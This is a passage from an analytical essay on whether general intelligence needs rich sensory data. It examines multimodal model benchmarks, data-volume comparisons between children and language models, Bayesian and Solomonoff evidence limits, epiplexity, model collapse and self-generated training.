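| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
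| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

Images added 2.3 percentage points on average, far less than the roughly 13 points gained by moving from the small Qwen2 text model to the large one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 69 per cent overall, but 92 per cent on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, senses it had never had. People scored 88 per cent on those questions. On visual questions the model scored only 60 per cent, against 85 for people, although vision is the one sense its image training might have helped with. The text model Qwen-Max had the highest visual score of any model, at 61 per cent.

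The visual questions were hard for a different reason. Many require the test-taker to work out the result of rotating a numeral or folding a rectangle, and most of the others to compare familiar things. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were poor at spatial reasoning, not that they lacked particular facts. They also think that models trained on captioned still pictures learn mostly surface features, and so don't learn what happens when things move. Most of the models tested date from 2024, so we can't infer from their failures what later ones can do.

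Chalmers had predicted that images would make little difference to tasks set in words, provided that models trained with and without them had the same information. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that models trained on images of document pages consistently outperformed models trained on text from the same documents. This comparison does not meet his condition, because turning a page into plain text removes its figures and layout. The images also showed pages, which are very different from physical surroundings such as a room.

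Training on text can help with vision too. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that models acquire "visual priors" from text alone and can use these priors once developers connect the models to images. It attributes part of this to general reasoning ability, which transfers from words to pictures.

### Models in 2026

The leading models now train on images as well as text, so their successes no longer show what text alone can do. R1, a text-only model that DeepSeek built from V3 and released in January 2025, is one clearer case. It did about as well in competition mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time. This is good evidence that a system can solve more than one kind of hard problem without ever receiving an image or a sound.

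Newer models that are also trained on images don't respond to words as people do either. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They asked each model for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". People often answer with feelings and bodily states. The models gave fewer of these and more words that merely go with the noun. For each noun, the researchers compared the models' mix of answers with people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97.

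When models instead rated nouns on scales such as emotion, touch and colour, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the free answers. So the models have much of the knowledge but don't use it as people do unless asked.

The models' free answers didn't become reliably more human as the models got stronger. We'd expect them to if broad ability depended on grounding concepts the way humans do. The simplest explanation is that a system can become very capable with concepts organised quite differently from ours. This is evidence against the view that intelligence requires human experience, though it leaves open whether intelligence requires experience of some other kind.

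### Borrowed experience

A better reply for a defender of Caledonian2 is that people with senses wrote nearly everything these models learned from. When a model correctly answers that a pineapple is rougher than a pear, it relies on people who touched both. Chalmers accepts this and says that even a pure language model has an indirect sort of sensory grounding. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the same difficulty about Xu's results. If language already carries a great deal of sensory information, comparing text models with people doesn't cleanly separate the effects of language from those of sensory experience.

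People can pass on such knowledge very efficiently. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of about 2,400 words. This raised the correlation between how the model and people arranged other words by sensation and movement from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model hadn't simply memorised a list. But training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, so the model trained on ratings may mostly have learned how people fill in rating scales.

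Once we allow for borrowed experience, the developmental claim could still mean that each mind must have rich senses of its own, and text-trained models are strong evidence against that. If it means only that somebody must have sensed the world at some point, the models can't refute it, but this is a much weaker claim, because it would allow a mind with no senses to become generally intelligent as long as someone gave it a library. Caledonian2's argument was about people who had perceived nothing except the signal, and it would lose most of its force if a few shelves of books could make up for the experience they lacked.

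The claim could also mean that a mind needs rich data of some kind, sensory or not. Language models don't refute this version, because their training text is plentiful, varied and highly structured. The text lacks only the fourth property of rich experience, which is responsiveness to what the learner does. During the first stage of training, the next word is the same whatever the model predicted. Models still learn a surprising amount this way, which suggests that responsive input isn't always necessary for learning. But developers then add training in which people or automatic checks reward good answers, and R1 gained much of its skill at mathematics in this second stage.

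To remove borrowed experience altogether, researchers would have to train a model on data that no sensing creature had shaped. They have come closest with programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It received no sensory data, only positions and results. But it could only play board games, so it wasn't generally intelligent.

### A child, a Braille reader and a model

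The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that text is too scarce to teach a machine how the world works. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 100 trillion bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much through vision alone. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives another version, in which the child has received 50 times as much data as the largest language models.

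The two versions differ mainly in their estimates of how much data each optic nerve fibre carries. Le's figures are based on ten bytes a second for each of a million fibres per eye. The estimate from retinal recordings is ten million bits a second for the whole retina, or ten *bits* a second per fibre, an eighth as much. The table uses this lower figure. It also uses a Braille reading speed of 100 words a minute, less than half the 238 that *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives for reading print.

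| Learner | Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted child, first four years | 16,000 waking hours; two eyes at 10 million bits a second each | 144 trillion bytes |
| Language model | 10 trillion tokens; 0.75 words per token; 6 bytes per word | 45 trillion bytes |
| Lifelong Braille reader | 4 hours a day for 60 years; 100 words a minute; 6 bytes per word | 3.2 billion bytes |

On these assumptions, the child's eyes deliver about three times as much data as the model's training text contains. The model gets about 14,000 times as much text as the Braille reader. A lifetime of Braille is still around 6,000 times as much data as the flickering stars had sent by the time they first stopped.

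One objection to LeCun's figures is that most visual data are repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred million bytes and learns almost nothing new. Suppose, for illustration, that we could compress the visual data a hundredfold and the text fivefold without losing anything important. The child would then have 1.4 trillion bytes and the model 9 trillion, which reverses LeCun's comparison. A hundredfold may be too much, because the retina already removes some repetition. But the comparison can't support a strong conclusion when its result depends on how far we assume the visual data can be compressed.

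LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues that this is an advantage, because a system that teaches itself by predicting one part of its data from another can learn only if the parts are related. Wood's chicks support his point, since they learned well from a slowly turning object, whose successive views resembled each other. Some redundancy is therefore useful, but each additional byte of redundant video may still be less useful than a byte of text.

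Evidence from people who lack a sense is a more serious problem for his argument. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that such comparisons should include blind and deafblind people. A deafblind child takes in about 7 trillion bytes through touch in four years, on the older estimate of a million bits a second. That is a twentieth of what the sighted child sees and less than a sixth of the model's text. If intelligence depended mainly on the number of bytes, deafblind people should be far less intelligent than sighted ones, and Helen Keller's career would be very hard to explain. The commenter also says we should count the images that today's leading models train on, which would bring their totals closer to the child's or beyond.

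### A child's quantity of words

Children need far fewer words than models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. GPT-3, a text model from 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is more than 6,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, has tested how well models can learn from a number of words closer to what a child hears. Entrants train their models on no more than 100 million words, which a child would take about eight years to hear at Frank's maximum rate. The first year's tests mostly covered grammar and understanding of short texts, and the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. So a modest amount of text seems to be enough to learn a good deal of grammar. But these models went through the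 same text many times, and none had a range of abilities close to a leading model's.

LeCun might say that a child needs fewer words because she can also see what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested part of this idea with 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one small child's head. A network trained on these recordings picked the picture that matched a word 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Sight evidently helps a learner attach names to things. But when the BabyLM organisers added a track with images the same year, no entry beat the simple models they had supplied for comparison.

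Blind children provide stronger evidence that vision isn't the main reason children need far fewer words than language models. Those Landau and Gleitman followed learned to talk normally after a mild initial delay, and there is no reason to think they heard thousands of times as many words as sighted children. Deaf children of signing parents learn language without hearing any. Perhaps any one sense is enough, or perhaps children rely more on built-in expectations and on people who answer them.

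Researchers have begun to study that last possibility. In 2025 the competition introduced a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a larger one, which responds to it as a parent responds to a child. But the larger model has usually been trained on trillions of words, so its replies can pass on what it learned from far more data than a child receives.

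## How much can be learned from little data

The exhaustion claim is that a mind with sparse data soon runs out of things to learn. Text-trained models are the opposite case, because they have an enormous amount to read. To test the claim, we need to know how much a short message can teach and what a thinker can still work out after the message ends.

### Evidence in bits

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing your confidence in a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and you initially think it is a thousand times more likely to be fair. A two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads, so every head you see doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. Ten heads in a row multiply those odds by 1,024, making the two possibilities about equally likely. Evidence that doubles the odds of a hypothesis is one bit, so the ten heads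 gave you ten bits.

The rule doesn't supply the starting odds. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to set them, now called Solomonoff induction. Every hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the data, and shorter programs start with more weight. A program of *K* bits gets a weight of 2^−*K*, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program starts at about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program at about one in a million.

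A hypothesis whose shortest program is *K* bits long therefore starts with odds of about 1 to 2^*K* relative to all its rivals combined. Each bit of evidence in its favour doubles those odds, so about *K* bits make them even (2^−*K* × 2^*K* = 1). Ten more bits make the hypothesis about a thousand times likelier than all its rivals combined.

A message of *n* bits can't supply much more than *n* bits of evidence. Any theory about the message has to compete with the hypothesis that the message is random, which gives every possible *n*-bit message a probability of 2^−*n*. Even if a theory predicts the whole message perfectly, its odds against the random hypothesis improve by a factor of only 2^*n*. If a theory takes 8,000 bits to write down, a 100-bit message can't bring it anywhere near even odds, however clever the reader is.

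Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every set of data. The weights also depend on the programming language. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. This difference hardly matters with a trillion bits of data, but it could matter a great deal with a few thousand.

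### How much of the first grid is useful

The first grid in Yudkowsky's story has 131,072 cells of 32 bits each, or 4,194,304 bits in total. Some of his defenders guess that the basic laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte (8,192 bits). The grid has 512 times that many bits, so it seems to contain far more evidence than anyone could need to work out those laws.

But most of those bits may be redundant. Neighbouring parts of a picture usually look alike, so someone who has seen part of it can predict much of the rest without knowing any physics. Correct predictions support a theory of physics only when simpler hypotheses can't make them.

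We can measure this with a two-part code, which adds the length of each hypothesis's program to the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The hypothesis with the shortest total is the most probable, and every bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1,000-bit program can use the neighbours of each cell to predict all but 4 of the cell's 32 bits, and that adding the laws of physics makes the program 8,192 bits longer and lets it predict slightly more.

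| Hypothesis | Program | Bits left to record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid is random | almost 0 | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 |
| Neighbouring cells are alike | 1,000 | 524,288 | 525,288 |
| Physics, if it saves 0.1 bit per cell | 9,192 | 511,181 | 520,373 |
| Physics, if it saves 0.05 bit per cell | 9,192 | 517,734 | 526,926 |

If physics saves a tenth of a bit per cell, it does better than the hypothesis that neighbouring cells are alike by 4,915 bits, which is an overwhelming margin. If it saves half as much, it does worse by 1,638 bits, and a rational reader would keep the other hypothesis. Even in the first case, only about 13,000 bits of the grid, or 0.3 per cent of the total, are evidence for the physics.

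Real text is also highly redundant. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, needs only 0.855 bits to record each byte of text from before its cutoff date. A byte is eight bits, so the model can predict almost nine tenths of the raw data. It can do this only because it was trained on a vast amount of text, and far more of the same page would be new to a reader who didn't know English.

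### Relativity from a falling apple

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argues that Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. The first few frames would indeed teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, the middle of the red patch has moved more than its edges, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to notice acceleration.

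After that, the returns diminish quickly. Once the reasoner is confident that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 21 adds very little to the first 20. A better camera doesn't necessarily help, since even a 400-megapixel photograph is black if the lens cap is on. The later grids in Yudkowsky's story also bring diminishing returns.

More frames of an apple also can't show what makes it fall. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is

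6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

The gravitational pull between the two apples would move each one about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple with several billion times as much force. The reasoner doesn't know what wind is, and placing two apples together might change the airflow in a way that looks like attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 18th century, but he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a sealed enclosure.

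Many other theories fit the video just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to assume that an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies below the picture. Even then, the video can't show whether the force weakens with the square of the distance or with the cube, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes.

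The effects of general relativity are even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface, a clock runs slower than one a metre higher by about one part in ten thousand trillion. The classic evidence came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 arcseconds a century according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) (titotal says 38). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Astronomers also measured the bending of starlight near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. Neither effect would be visible in a video of an apple unless the sky was in the background, and even then a webcam could hardly measure them.

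titotal also played a trick on readers by inviting them to study two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and work out how they might reveal relativity. Both pictures were computer graphics, and the code behind them contained neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity. A reasoner that had deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

### Considering a theory without believing it

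Most of titotal's argument is against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky never said that the superintelligence would be confident in general relativity, and a theory can be worth considering long before anyone has the evidence to confirm it.

This reply is correct, but it makes the apple much less important. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every theory that a program can express, including general relativity, before the first frame arrives. If two theories predict the same frames, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds between them, however many there are. If the program for relativity is 50 bits longer than the program for Newton's theory, relativity starts about a thousand trillion times less likely and stays that way until some observation distinguishes them.

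A real superintelligence couldn't keep every possible theory in mind, so the claim has to mean that relativity would be on a shortlist. Defenders say that relativity is simpler than it looks, because its equations are very short for someone who has mastered the geometry of curved spaces. Critics answer that you first have to specify that geometry, while Newton's law takes only a few symbols. To describe a falling apple, it's enough to say that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate, which is simpler than either theory.

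Defenders have a better argument when they point out that a real picture contains far more than a falling object, including shadows, reflections, colours and perhaps drops of water that bend light. A reasoner might get to relativity by studying light, as Einstein partly did. But an ordinary webcam records only three broad bands of colour, which leaves out most of the detail a physicist would want. Nobody seems to have identified which measurements in the picture favour relativity, which should be possible if the evidence is there.

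### What the prior has to contain

All these arguments depend heavily on the thinker's starting assumptions. We can fit any video perfectly with a hypothesis that only lists its pixels in order. We reject that hypothesis because it is long and predicts nothing further, but we didn't learn from the video to give more weight to hypotheses that are shorter and predict more.

The choice of prior can even determine whether a theory looks likely or unlikely. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes giving more weight to theories that fit the structure of already tested physics. Such a prior would have counted strongly against general relativity if calculated from the physics of 1900, but would have favoured it if calculated from special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905. This reconstruction relies on hindsight, as the paper admits, but it shows that what someone learns from a new observation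 depends heavily on what they already knew.

Programs that discover physical laws tend to get much of their knowledge from their builders. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described one that found laws such as the conservation of energy from the movements of pendulums. The program found the equations, but people had done the difficult work of deciding what to measure. Schmidt and Lipson gave it measurements of position and speed, not raw video, and told it to look for quantities that stay constant. The pendulums were also heavy enough for air resistance to be unimportant.

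All this supports Caledonian2's remark that deriving more information takes "a very wide knowledge base", but it doesn't show that the knowledge must come through the thinker's own senses. A genome can supply some of it, and a library can supply much more.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that physicists had almost no data that contradicted Newton when Einstein began work on general relativity. They had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all masses equally, and they attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns only by reducing its prediction errors would have found hardly any errors to reduce. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't come up with the assumptions.

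He argues that Einstein got them by imagining physical sensations. His main examples, described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, are a falling person who no longer feels gravity and a physicist in an accelerating lift in space. He therefore suggests that machines need a realistic simulated world to experiment in. If he is right, at least one kind of intelligence depends on something like sensory experience.

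But Einstein had never ridden a lift through space. He needed to know that everything falls at the same rate, which a thinker could learn from any physics textbook without feeling it. We can't tell from one case whether such a thinker would have the same idea. Zahavy's history also counts against the exhaustion claim. The data on gravity had hardly changed for decades when Einstein produced his revolutionary theory, which he couldn't have done if physicists had already extracted everything from those data.

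### Models that have not read Einstein

In 2026 several groups trained models on old texts, partly to see whether a model could repeat such discoveries. Modern models can't be used for this test because their training data already includes the discoveries. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to pretend it lives in an earlier year does not reliably remove what it learned about later years.

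Another experiment shows how much recognition can help. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could pick which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Lorentz kept the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. With the real names included, the model chose correctly in 87 per cent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced all the names, it scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. It still chose correctly between relativity and Lorentz's theory every time, probably because it recognised the formula.

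Models trained only on old texts avoid this problem if no later text gets in, which is hard to guarantee. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard base version of GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), includes some later data, so its developer made a stricter version. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes further training in which the model had to explain observations that 19th-century physics couldn't, such as radioactive decay. But someone who knows the answer chose those observations, and knowing which facts matter is a large part of making the discovery.

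A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters, and its training texts run to 1930, too late to test it on relativity. *Introducing talkie* treats it as an open question whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Such a discovery would be good evidence against Zahavy's position. A failure would be harder to interpret, because these models are small by current standards and were trained on far less text than the leading ones.

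### What thinking can and can't add

Information theory has a precise rule about what a thinker can get from a message. Let *X* be some unknown part of the world, *Y* the data and *Z* anything a thinker produces from *Y* without another source of information about *X*. The data-processing inequality says that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

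Suppose a closed box contains two coins, each equally likely to show heads or tails. A photograph of the inside shows only the first coin, so it removes one of the two bits of uncertainty. Even a superintelligence could not work out from the photograph how the second coin landed. But if you already know that the coins are glued together so that they match, you can work out both from the same photograph. The inequality still holds, because the glued coins have only one bit of uncertainty between them.

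Caledonian2 is right that a thinker with a single video can eventually learn everything the video reveals about its source, and that further thought can't add to that. But thinking can still work out what follows from the information the thinker already has.

The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is easy to write down, and that description completely determines its factors. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that they are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, which he reportedly said had taken him three years of Sundays to find. Mathematicians learned something new from his announcement, though an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could have worked out the factors from the number alone.

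The game-playing program AlphaZero is a much larger example. It started with only the rules of a game, which already determine the best moves in every position. Finzi and colleagues point out that the standard theories imply it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning procedure are both short. Yet it became better than any human player, and the knowledge it plays with fills a large network.

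The difference matters for recent claims about physics. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity that he worked out with help from the model GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that reactions were mixed and that the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Even if the calculations are all correct, they show only what follows from the theory's assumptions. According to Science 2.0, any new theory of quantum gravity must be tested against data that nobody has yet collected.

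The uploaded Einstein would be in the same position. He could spend a decade between frames working out what each of his theories predicts. He would then know what to look for in the next frame, though he still wouldn't know which theory was true.

### Structure for a limited learner

Older measures of information ignore how hard something is to work out. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

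They start with the two-part code from the grid, but allow only programs that finish within a time limit *T*. Of these, they choose the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + average number of bits needed to record the data using *P*.

The first term, for the best program, is called the epiplexity. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to this learner. A string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because nothing in it helps to predict the rest. The repeating string 010101 also has very little, because a very short program can describe it. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains patterns that take a long program to capture.

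The limit on computing time changes what counts as a pattern. Suppose a good encryption program turns a secret key of 100 bits into a million digits. Someone with unlimited time could find the key and reproduce every digit. No realistic learner without the key could distinguish the digits from noise, so nearly all their content is time-bounded entropy.

A learner with limited computing power may also need to know more than the process that generated its data. In the Game of Life, each square on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules take only a few lines to write, but running them produces "gliders", small shapes that travel diagonally across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but a learner that can't run them quickly enough gains by learning about gliders and what happens when they collide, though neither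 is written into the rules.

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and plot how many bits it needs to predict each new piece of data. A simple estimate is the area between this curve and its final level. If the number falls steadily from 5 bits to 1 over the first million pieces and then stays there, the area is ½ × 4 × 1,000,000, or two million bits of structure. If the data are random, the curve stays flat and the area is zero.

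Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to help explain why training on text transfers to new tasks more broadly than training on images does. This is a better way to approach LeCun's comparison than counting bytes. But epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure it measures is useful for any particular task, and it depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of data from a simulator can collapse once the learner also gets the simulator's code. So far, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which is much slower than the growth in what large models seem to learn.

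Epiplexity makes "soon" in the exhaustion claim easier to define. A learner has exhausted its data when it has found all the structure that its computing power allows. With a faster computer, it may find more structure in the same data, and Caledonian2 had imagined Einstein running on a very fast computer.

### Eating one's own output

Remembering something doesn't use it up, so people can't literally have "cannibalized themselves for data", in Caledonian2's phrase. The closest real equivalent is a model trained on text it generated.

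In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse, an effect the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When each model learns only from text generated by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text, and the model generates a thousand words to train its successor. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any later one. By the data-processing inequality, no copy in this chain can contain more information about the original than the copy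 before it.

Collapse isn't inevitable. Shumailov's models degraded much less when a tenth of the original data remained in the training set. Later in 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data in each generation with keeping everything and adding to it. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times larger after ten. If the learner keeps all the data, the error after *n* generations is at most

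1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the original. That is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with language models and image generators had similar results.

Checking generated data before training on it can also prevent collapse. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on generated solutions to mathematical problems and on generated news summaries. They found that discarding the bad ones stopped the decline, even when the checker made some mistakes. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the checker adds information that the generator lacked.

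An isolated thinker can use both methods. Einstein could return to the original frames and check his algebra. A person who only reminisced, without checking the memories against anything, might drift as the networks in Shumailov's experiment did. But the story's analysts keep the complete record and test one another's theories against it, so there is no reason to expect the same drift in them.

### Rereading and setting one's own problems

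A learner can also get more from the same data by going over it again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that language models learned almost as much from text repeated up to four times as from the same amount of new text, but that further repetition helped less.

Better training methods have since raised that limit. Konwoo Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that stronger penalties against memorising the text, combined with averaging the predictions of several models, let them match ordinary training with about a fifth of the data. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found the same year that diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage, kept benefiting from repetition far longer than models that predict only the next word. So the point at which a model can learn nothing more from a text depends partly on how it is trained. Finzi and colleagues add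 that some orderings of the same data lead a model to learn more structure and do better on unfamiliar tasks, even though they make the data harder to predict.

A more ambitious approach is to have a model generate its own exercises. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which a model writes small programming puzzles and tries to solve them. A computer checks the answers by running the code. Although this stage of training used no human-written exercises, the model did better overall on programming and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of them.

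Reliable checking seems to be crucial. Chengsong Huang and colleagues built a similar system the same year, called R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets mathematical problems and another solves them. R-Zero has no outside checker and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its scores improved at first, but as the problems got harder, the share of its accepted answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent in three rounds. A system that keeps training on its own mistakes comes close to what Caledonian2 described.

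Mathematicians can use software such as Lean to check every step of a proof. IO+ reports that Google DeepMind researchers used it in 2026 to confirm an AI system's solutions to nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. Solving the problems required a long search and a way to recognise a correct proof, but no new observations.

All these systems started from models already trained on a huge amount of text, so they are much more like the uploaded Einstein than a newborn with only the flickering stars to learn from.
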